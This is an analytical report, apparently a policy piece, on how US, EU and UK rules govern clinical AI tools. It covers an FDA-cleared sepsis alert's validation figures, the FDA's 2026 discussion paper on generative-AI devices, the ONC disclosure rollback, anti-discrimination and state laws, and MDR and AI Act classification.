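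Bayesian Health submitted a study of 7,732 stays at four hospitals. A computer screened out stays with no sign of infection and related organ damage, and doctors reviewed the rest and found sepsis in 233 stays, about 3% of the total. The tool flagged 185 of these within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4%. Its specificity was 89.5%. Patients can trigger several flags, and 221 of the 1,895 flags in the study were correct. That is a positive predictive value of 11.7%, or between seven and eight false flags for each correct one.

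Before the study, the company had set a pass mark that required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity passed easily, but sensitivity failed, with an interval of 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA still cleared the device based on the "totality of device performance", including its results for each flag. It also considered that the new tool screens all comers, while about 22% of the patients in the ImmunoScore's main analysis had sepsis.

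That decision is defensible, because finding sepsis is harder among patients whom nobody suspects of having it. But it makes "substantially equivalent" a looser standard than it sounds, since the two products have different uses in different patients, and one of them missed its target. A hospital would not learn this from the word "cleared" alone, so the ten-page public summary is worth reading before a purchase.

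### What clearance leaves unproved

Neither file contains evidence that the software helps patients. Bayesian Health compared its flags with doctors' later judgement of who had sepsis, but did not report whether flagged patients received antibiotics sooner or were more likely to survive. Prenosis reported mortality, which rose from zero in the low category to 18% in the very high one, but this shows only that the score tracks how ill patients are. The company calculated the scores afterwards, partly from frozen blood samples, so they could not have influenced treatment. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, who published the validation in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, describe the tool only as "potentially improving" outcomes.

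Earliness is unproved too. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports the company's description of its product as the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The study counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours of onset, apparently on either side, and the public summary has no figure for how many came before onset or before staff had begun treatment. (If the company's description is right, Epic's alert, which hundreds of hospitals use on patients nobody suspects of sepsis, did not have clearance at that point.)

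The study found no statistically significant differences by race, sex, age or ethnicity, but with only 233 septic stays to divide among the groups, it could easily have missed a real difference. The company did not validate the tool in children, on maternity wards, in patients within 90 minutes of surgery or in unstabilised trauma patients, so a hospital that used it everywhere would be going beyond the evidence. The clearance also covers only one portion of the company's TREWS platform, according to Medical Device Network, so a buyer would need to ask which functions fall outside it.

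### The August 2026 discussion paper

No language-model tool had been through any of these routes when the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. It is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, and comments closed on 19 October. The FDA stressed that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and does not address whether its ideas fit within the agency's existing legal powers.

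Generative AI is hard to evaluate with the older methods because it can accept almost any input and produce almost any output, and the FDA thinks this range is too large to test in full.

The paper starts with risk, which the FDA would assess on two axes. The first is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares this approach to the standard risk analysis for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The more a tool does on its own, the less chance anyone has to catch a mistake, so an error is more likely to cause harm.

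The paper does not classify specific hospital products, but the language model that searches a chart and proposes diagnoses can be roughly classified as follows.

| What the model does | Activity | Consequence if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a chart before a ward round | Non-directive | Usually limited; severe if it omits a drug allergy |
| Lists possible causes of weeks of unexplained fever | Non-directive | Moderate, mostly delay |
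| Lists possible diagnoses at emergency triage | Non-directive | Severe |
| Names one diagnosis at triage and tells the doctor to start treatment | Action-directing | Severe |
| Enters orders that a doctor must approve | Action-taking under supervision | Depends on the order |

The same model could do all five, depending on the request, so the developer would have to restrict its answers or test it for the riskiest use. The model would probably also count as agentic, the FDA's term for systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps or use external tools, because it runs several searches before answering. The FDA has not proposed separate rules for agentic systems but has asked whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

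Functions that patients use directly may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognise an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

A tool can be placed on the grid without being a device. The fever list could be Non-Device CDS, in which case the framework would not apply to it, while the triage list is probably a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies the unclear device status of some tools as the first gap in the FDA's paper. The FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the generative tools now in health care may lie outside its device oversight but does not explain which.

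### Exams for software

The FDA is considering a two-stage approach to evaluation before sale. It calls the approach "competency-based" and has modelled it loosely on how doctors train, obtain a licence, practise under supervision and are periodically reassessed.

The developer first benchmarks the tool, running it on reusable sets of test questions or cases to see whether it has the clinical knowledge, analytic ability and safety behaviour its intended use requires. Clinical confirmation follows, because a test set may not reveal problems with users, workflow or particular patients. Lenz lists the methods under consideration: running the tool on past patients' real records, "shadow" deployment (a silent trial), conversations with actors playing patients, clinician review of the outputs, and prospective studies.

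Existing research on diagnostic models resembles both stages. Brodeur and colleagues in effect benchmarked o1 when they tested it on published teaching cases, and their comparison on real emergency records was closer to clinical confirmation. Neither test would be enough for a product, because the FDA wants to evaluate the finished device that the clinician uses, including its search step and instructions.

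Lenz, who writes on the FDA Law Blog, regards the methods as reasonable and familiar. Lenz says benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that new names may only cause confusion. The more serious objection is that device makers derive acceptance criteria from a specification of what the product should do, and the paper does not explain how to write one for software whose answers vary. It leaves open, for example, how many of the lists must contain the right diagnosis and how many dangerous suggestions per thousand are too many. Lenz argues that these questions should come before the discussion of risk and testing. That seems right, because without answers a developer can run every recommended test and still not know whether the product has passed. The sepsis case shows that even a clear pass mark does not bind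 the FDA, but at least everyone could see that the product had missed it.

The comparison with doctors has also drawn legal criticism. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and foresee confusion among regulators. The comparison also has a practical weakness, because a doctor who passes a hard exam can usually be trusted with easier work, but a language model that correctly identifies a rare disease may still misread a date. Exams for software therefore need to cover ordinary tasks too.

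### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Suggested monitoring includes repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for declines in performance.

The case for the trade is that testers cannot anticipate everything clinicians will ask, so some faults will appear only in use. Current quality rules do not handle such faults well. Lenz explains that the rules require new verification after release when the manufacturer changes the design, but a generative tool's performance may drift without any deliberate change. Change control plans agreed in advance could help with deliberate changes.

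Relying more on evidence collected after sale puts the patients treated in the early months at risk, and the monitoring has to work. A false sepsis flag leaves a record that someone can check against the eventual diagnosis. If a list of possible diagnoses omits the right disease and the doctor doesn't think of it either, the error may not be found until much later, if ever. Lenz doubts that the FDA would accept this approach anyway. Its guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

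Manufacturers may resist the monitoring that the FDA's discussion paper proposes in exchange for less evidence before sale. Before the paper, the FDA had asked how to monitor AI devices in real use and received more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reported that device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing framework and that industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements, while patients called for stronger reporting. If the industry's opposition prevails, the proposal would relax the evidence required before sale without adding the monitoring meant to make up for it. The exchange looks acceptable for a tool that summarises charts for an unhurried reader, but it would be hard to justify for one that lists diagnoses at triage.

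### Models that someone else built

Many developers build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that a company such as OpenAI makes and others adapt for particular uses. These developers may know little about how the model was trained, and its owner can update it. According to Covington, the FDA still considers the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. The agency asks what contracts or technical controls would let a manufacturer detect and respond to changes in the underlying model.

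It also suggests master files, which would let a foundation model's owner voluntarily send the FDA information about the model. The agency would keep the information confidential, and device makers could refer to the file with the owner's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, explained the idea to MedTech Dive by comparing it to drugs, where a maker of gel capsules can disclose its recipe to the FDA without revealing it to the drug company that uses the capsules.

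This would mean device makers don't need to obtain confidential information that they have no power to demand. But the scheme is voluntary, and a company that sells its model to every industry may see little reason to take part for a few medical customers. Hospitals would benefit only indirectly, because they could not read the file.

### Reactions and the FDA's timetable

The paper drew hundreds of comments from patients, providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want developers, not doctors, to be held responsible for the tools' safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

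Companies disagree about how much they need new rules. Elad Walach, chief executive of the imaging company Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili, whose company UpDoc uses AI agents to follow up with patients between visits, praised the paper and warned that without FDA leadership companies would face a patchwork of rules. Before the paper came out, Al-Faruque (January 2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device lobby AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review routes.

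Covington also criticizes the FDA for not saying what level of evidence any part of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. The FDA says that testing and monitoring could increase with risk. A developer whose tool lists diagnoses at triage can therefore tell that the FDA would consider the tool risky, but not whether the tool needs a De Novo request or premarket approval, or how many patients the developer must study.

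Final guidance on generative AI will take time. The FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on AI-enabled devices in general (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA says the general guidance covers what a manufacturer should submit and how it should manage a device throughout its life. Even if the generative AI draft arrives on schedule, the agency will seek comments before finalising it. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

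### No authorised generative device yet

After the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none that used generative AI. That still appears to be the case in early December 2026.

Neither of two recent announcements was an FDA clearance of software that writes reports. In September the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth that is built on a foundation model, but Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software that detects and marks suspected abnormalities. In late November Harrison.ai announced a breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Aidoc and others hold similar designations. The designation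 gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not permit it to sell the product.

The FDA has admitted some generative tools to a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice. Outside the pilot, according to Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", limited to administrative work or established guidelines until the agency explains what it will require.

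When a company offers a hospital a language model that suggests diagnoses, the hospital cannot count FDA review as a reason to buy it. The company must be relying on the decision-support exemption, on enforcement discretion or on a claim that the function is administrative, and the hospital should ask which one applies to each use. A company will eventually have to take a triage version through review. Because there is no generative device to serve as a predicate, the most likely route is De Novo. The special controls in that first order would then apply to every similar product, as the controls in the ImmunoScore's order did for sepsis tools.

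## Rules for tools the FDA does not review

A hospital has legal duties even when its tool is Non-Device CDS, falls under enforcement discretion or comes from its own programmers. Several agencies and states impose these duties, hardly any of which concern the accuracy of the tool's advice. HIPAA, the federal privacy law for health data, limits how the hospital and the developer may use patient records, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a developer that makes false claims. Only one federal rule has required developers to explain how they built and tested predictive tools that the FDA may never see. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software, has repealed those requirements, effective 28 December 2026.

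### What developers had to disclose under HTI-1

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes certification as voluntary, but a developer that wants hospital customers has little choice but to seek it. Hospitals need certified electronic health records to take part in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program, which can reduce payments to hospitals that do not meet its requirements. According to the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals had a certified record in 2021.

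In January 2024 ONC issued the HTI-1 rule, which added conditions on predictive decision support from January 2025. The rule covered any model that learns from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation, if the developer supplied it as part of certified software. It applied to language models too, whether or not the FDA regarded the tool as a device. Epic had to comply for its sepsis model. Duke's Scout runs inside Epic's record, but Duke built it, so Epic did not have to disclose anything about it.

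For each tool, the developer had to give users 31 items of information, which ONC called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health-care AI, lists the main kinds. A hospital considering a sepsis alert could use them as follows.

| Source information | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | Look for a financial interest in the result |
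| Intended use and patients | Keep the alert off wards it was not meant for, such as maternity |
| Known risks and limits | Put them in staff training |
| Training data | Compare those patients with its own |
| Validation and performance | See whether any test site resembles it, and what PPV to expect in a silent trial |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Find out who will look for drift, and how often |

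Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools and keep the information up to date. The rule did not require a minimum accuracy, so a developer could comply with a poor model as long as it described the model honestly.

### How HTI-5 removed the requirements

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping these requirements in a rule called HTI-5. The law firm Reed Smith reported that the proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, and that ONC justified the change to the source information requirements by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. HTI-1's requirements had then been in force for less than a year, which left little time to demonstrate it.

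ONC released the final version on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removes only 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements after all. As proposed, though, developers no longer have to display source information for their predictive tools, keep it current or manage the tools' risks. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 December 2026 as the effective date. Developers may take down source information after that date, so hospitals should first save a copy for every tool they run.

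Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasoning that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. The first claim is probably true, but clinicians giving care were never the main readers. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that hospitals' purchasing, safety and governance staff were the people who used the information. The argument about the FDA is weaker still, because it applies to a sepsis alert, which is a device, but not to a readmission score or a chart-searching language model that the FDA does not review.

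The post recommends making the 31 items a term of the purchase contract and requiring them again with each model update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital buying whatever its record supplier offers has much less bargaining power and is less likely to have anyone who could test the tool instead.

Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, in which software helps decide whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it, gives some idea of what outside checks can find. In the trial's first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved, and the public learned of this only through a records lawsuit. Outsiders also needed the records to question the software's decisions in Texas, where it approved 62% of requests and the rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The increase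 does not prove that the software was wrong in all the additional cases, since it may have been designed to pass doubtful requests to people.

### Discrimination through decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every hospital because of Medicare and Medicaid. In the Federal Register (2024), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule with a section on "patient care decision support tools". It places three duties on the hospital:

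- It must not discriminate through such a tool on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses that take any of these traits as an input.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Hospitals had to comply with the last two requirements by 1 May 2025. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the definition of a tool includes paper triage flowcharts as well as software, but only where the tool bears on clinical decisions. The definition applies whether or not the FDA regulates the tool.

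Epic's sepsis model uses age, so a hospital that runs it has to put it on the list. A language model that processes the whole chart receives the patient's age and sex, and often their race or disabilities, so it is safest to list every such tool. To reduce the risk, testing performance separately in each group is usually a better first step than removing the trait. In the Boston data, sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest patients as in the youngest, and a model without age as an input might perform worse for both groups.

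The duty to identify tools does not cover those that discriminate without using any of the listed traits. The best-known case is an algorithm that chose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 and Conteh and colleagues discuss. It did not use race, but it predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for illness, and less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer's group calculated that correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but a hospital that searched only for race and sex variables would have missed it.

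HHS said in 2024 that it would judge "reasonable efforts" partly by a hospital's size and resources, and partly by what the developer had told the hospital about the tool. Hospitals could use the source information disclosed under HTI-1 to find out which traits a model used. ONC has cited the non-discrimination rule as a reason for removing these disclosures, even though they helped hospitals comply with it.

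The section 1557 rule is still in force, except where it extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A federal court struck down those provisions in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that they are void to that extent. HHS (2026) announced on 1 June that the core protections remain in effect. As the compliance date approached, the American College of Radiology observed that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised itself, which made its enforcement intentions unclear. A hospital that takes no steps to comply may not hear from federal regulators for years, but the duty would still apply if a patient complained.

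### State laws

States regulate clinical AI mainly by requiring someone to tell the patient that AI was used or to review its output. Conteh and colleagues describe these state rules as a patchwork, with California's among the strictest. Two laws matter most for tools the FDA does not review.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since 1 January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write a message to a patient about their clinical condition. The message must include a notice that AI produced it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law covers a letter about test results sent without that review, but not a list of possible diagnoses shown only to the doctor.

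Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect on 1 September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to suggest a diagnosis or a course of treatment from the patient's record. They must stay within the scope of their licence, review the records that the AI creates, and tell patients that they use it. A Texas doctor who asks a language model for a differential diagnosis must therefore tell the patient, which AB 3030 does not require of a doctor in California. A second Texas law, House Bill 149, has applied since January 2026 and requires health providers to tell patients when an AI system interacts with them. This covers tools such as chatbots, but not a sepsis score that runs in the background.

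None of these laws requires evidence that the tool works. They also depend on clinicians actually reviewing its output, which is hard to enforce when a busy doctor can approve a draft with one click.

### Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

The most detailed advice for hospitals is voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies. It asks hospitals to:

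- set up a governance structure and policies for AI;
- protect privacy and tell patients about AI where appropriate;
- secure the data and limit its use;
- monitor quality after deployment;
- report AI safety events, voluntarily and without identifying those involved;
- assess risk and bias;
- train staff.

For a hospital adopting a chart-searching language model, this would mean naming a committee to approve it, asking the developer how it was tested, checking samples of its answers after launch and giving staff a way to report bad ones. These steps are sensible, and most of them fill gaps in federal law. CHAI also publishes a model card template, which a hospital could attach to a contract in place of the information that HTI-1 required.

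The Joint Commission issued the document as guidance, not as an accreditation standard, so a hospital does not risk its accreditation by ignoring it. Medicare accepts Joint Commission accreditation as proof that a hospital meets its conditions for taking part, so if the Commission made the guidance a standard, it would bind accredited hospitals almost as firmly as a regulation. Even now, a lawyer for an injured patient could use the guidance to argue that a careful hospital would have monitored its tool.

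### Models that hospitals build themselves

The law is unsettled on whether the FDA can regulate a model that a hospital builds and uses only on its own patients. The four criteria for decision support apply to what software does, regardless of who wrote it, so a sepsis alarm built by a hospital appears to be a device. But the 510(k) requirement applies to devices introduced for commercial distribution, and a hospital that never sells its model can argue that it isn't distributing it. Hospitals can also cite a March 2025 decision in which a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule on tests that laboratories design and run themselves, holding that these tests are professional services, not devices. Software is somewhat different, because Congress excluded only certain software functions from the device definition, which suggests that it considered others to be devices.

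Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. The framework would neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports the proposal in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts who spoke to the society's news service supported it.

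The argument for full device regulation is that a missed case of sepsis harms the patient equally whoever wrote the software. Bayesian Health had to take its sepsis tool through FDA review, while a hospital could switch on its own alert with no outside check. The hospital would also be judging a product that its own staff had built and perhaps hoped to publish or sell. However, Bayesian Health's review took more than a year. A hospital that wanted to retrain its model for a changing patient population might need repeated reviews, and many would give up and buy a commercial product that fits their patients less well.

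Hospitals have the best data for evaluating these tools because they can test them on their own patients, and a tool's accuracy elsewhere is a weak guide to its accuracy there. Duke also supports the case for leaving oversight to hospitals, since it put Scout through a randomised trial, a security review and an oversight committee before opening it to thousands of staff. But few hospitals have Duke's capacity for this work. Conteh and colleagues list unequal capacity for governance among the four main gaps in American regulation, and nothing now requires a hospital without an oversight committee to create one.

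A middle course therefore seems the most reasonable, but limiting it to academic medical centres would miss many of the tools that worry people, because about half of all hospitals with AI have a self-developed tool. A community hospital that instructs a general-purpose model to suggest diagnoses has arguably built a clinical tool, and it probably has fewer people able to test it than a university does. Rules that covered only universities would apply to the hospitals best able to oversee their own tools. Regulators would also have to decide how to treat a university's model when it spreads to affiliated hospitals, where the patients may be quite different.

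### Who owes what

Congress has not enacted such a framework. The table lists the duties that apply in early December 2026 to tools the FDA does not review.

| Source | Developer | Hospital | Clinician | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 | Disclose 31 items of source information and manage risks, for tools supplied with certified records | None | None | Binding until 28 December 2026 |
| Section 1557 | None, unless it receives federal health funds | Identify tools that use protected traits and reduce the risk of discrimination | The same, in a practice that receives federal funds | Binding; enforcement uncertain |
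| HIPAA | Protect patient data it handles for the hospital | Protect patient data | Follow the hospital's privacy rules | Binding |
| Federal Trade Commission | Make no deceptive claims | None in its role as user | None | Binding |
| California AB 3030 | None | Label AI-written clinical messages to patients | Review the message if it is to go without a label | Binding since January 2025 |
| Texas SB 1188 | None | Help its clinicians comply | Review AI-created records and tell patients about AI used for diagnosis | Binding since September 2025 |
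| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Supply information that the hospital asks for | Govern, monitor, train staff and report safety events | Complete training and report problems | Voluntary |
| Purchase contract | Whatever it has agreed to disclose or monitor | Ask for these terms and enforce them | None | Binding once signed |

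## Classification and duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European law has no counterpart to the American exemption for decision support, which lets a developer keep a tool out of device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, explaining the basis for a tool's advice does not change whether it is a device. Many tools that no American regulator reviews therefore need an outside assessment before EU hospitals can buy them.

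### Medical purpose

The MDR covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. The list includes prediction, so a sepsis score qualifies. The intended purpose is what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising. The EU guidance revised in June 2025 applies this test in the same way to embedded, cloud-based and mobile software (Syafinay, 2025, *EC revised guidance on qualification*).

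That guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators, and adds two conditions. The software must do more with data than store it, send it or run a simple search, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Philips program that checked prescriptions against a patient's data for contraindications, interactions and excessive doses, and held that this function was a device. A drug-allergy warning can therefore be a device in the EU even if it isn't one in the United States.

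Chart-reading language models are harder to classify. Finding last year's heart scan report is a simple search. A summary like Scout's is a new text that includes some findings and leaves out others, so a developer that sold a tool for writing such summaries to support treatment decisions would probably be selling a medical device. A tool that answers general questions from the literature is not intended to benefit an individual patient, unless the developer invites doctors to type in a patient's details.

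The EU's rules for tools that hospitals build themselves are clearer than those in the United States. The MDR lets a health institution make and use its own device without the usual certification, but the institution must have a quality management system, must not transfer the device to another legal entity, and must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital that built a sepsis alert only to save money would struggle to give that justification.

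### Rule 11

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify most class I software themselves. For class IIa and above, they need a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to examine their quality systems and technical files. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product.

Rule 11, as reproduced by the consultancy Johner Institute, puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is class IIa, or IIb if a change in vital signs could mean immediate danger. All other software is class I.

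Read literally, the rule would put a great deal of software in class III, because almost any wrong diagnosis could kill someone. The MDCG guidance avoids this by borrowing a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which weighs the patient's situation against the role of the software's output:

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
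|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

An output "drives" care if, for example, it helps staff triage patients or spot early signs of a disease. Ropes & Gray criticised the FDA for dropping this distinction. In Europe, though, the distinction affects only which class software falls into and never exempts it from regulation.

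Applying the grid to the tools discussed so far gives the following results. These are interpretations of the guidance, and a notified body could disagree.

| Tool | Likely class in the EU | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | IIb; III if sold as diagnosing sepsis | Class II device |
| Model that lists causes of weeks of unexplained fever | IIa | Can be Non-Device CDS |
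| The same model at emergency triage | IIb; III if it names the diagnosis | Probably a device |
| Long-term cardiovascular risk score | IIa | Enforcement discretion |
| Chart summary sold to support decisions | IIa | Usually not a device |
| Literature tool for general reference | Not a device | Not a device |

The two systems largely agree about the sepsis alert and differ most on tools for less urgent decisions. The FDA leaves the fever list and the cardiovascular score to the developer and the hospital, while in Europe a notified body must review both. This is an advantage for a small hospital that can't test much itself, but European buyers see less of the review's results. The FDA published a summary of Bayesian Health's study, whereas the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. The buyer of a class IIb sepsis alert therefore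 has to ask the manufacturer for its clinical evaluation.

A CE mark does not always mean that a notified body has examined the product under Rule 11. Manufacturers that self-certified their software as class I under the previous rules can keep selling it until the end of 2028 if they applied for a new certificate in time and have not significantly changed the design. A hospital should therefore ask to see the certificate.

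### High-risk status under the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, regulates AI in every industry, and most of its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, AI in medical products is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment under the device rules. Software in class IIa or above is therefore high-risk, while most class I software is not. In-house tools also appear not to be high-risk, since no notified body assesses them.

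The second route to high-risk status is the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses that qualify in their own right, including triage of emergency patients. A model that ranks people arriving in an emergency department by urgency could therefore be high-risk under both routes.

The Act calls the developer a "provider". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that it also covers providers outside the EU, so an American company selling to a Dutch hospital cannot ignore it. For a high-risk tool, the provider must:

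- manage risks throughout the tool's life, including foreseeable misuse, such as staff taking the absence of a sepsis alert as proof that a patient is well;
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and look for bias in them;
- keep technical documentation and build the tool to log events automatically;
- tell the hospital how accurate the tool is and where it fails;
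- design it so that a person can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it;
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- collect and analyse data on its performance after sale.

The data requirement is difficult to meet for a company that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's language model. The amended Act requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the company needs to comply. This goes further than the FDA's idea of voluntary master files. A small medical firm may still find it hard to get good terms from a large AI company.

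As deployer, the hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative, so a sepsis alert would be poorly suited to a ward that still records vital signs on paper. The hospital must also monitor the tool, and warn the provider and suspend use if it finds a serious risk. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell staff that they will be working with the system.

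Oversight is the weak point, because the Act does not explain in detail how to make it effective, as *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) observes. The paper describes a hypothetical clinic that introduces an accurate sepsis tool, has its doctors only check the output, and gives them more patients because checking is quick. The doctors would probably end up approving whatever the tool suggested. The clinic might still formally satisfy the Act, since it has assigned trained people to the task. Whether they have "authority" in practice depends on staffing, which regulators rarely see.

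A hospital also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give the hospital documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that wants to adapt a general-purpose model to suggest diagnoses should first check the supplier's terms for such a clause.

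### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk duties for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postpones them by a year. Its preamble blames late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect. The official text published by the European Union produces this timetable:

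| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Now | The MDR applies in full. Hospitals and developers must support AI literacy among their staff. |
| 2 December 2026 | Generative systems already on the market before August must mark their output as AI-generated. |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already covers them. |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in Annex III. |
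| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices. |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply. |

A European hospital that switches on a sepsis alert in December 2026 is subject to the device rules and data protection law but to very little of the AI Act. The Act's literacy duty still applies, but in a weaker form. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level.

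The marking duty now applies to older language-model tools. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that their extra time to comply ended on 2 December. Software that writes chart summaries must mark them in a machine-readable way unless an exception applies, for instance because the software only helps with standard editing. The mark shows where a text came from but not whether it is correct.

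One amendment now allows both developers and deployers, including hospitals, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. Safeguards include restricted access and deletion afterwards. Hospitals therefore have a clearer legal basis for checking whether an alert misses more cases in one ethnic group, but they are not required to check.

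The exemption for older products matters more than the delay. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a system before the starting date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company with a sepsis alert on the market in July 2028 could remain exempt for years. If retraining counted as a significant change, the company would also have a reason not to retrain a model that had drifted. Language-model tools would probably lose the exemption sooner, because developers often replace the underlying model.

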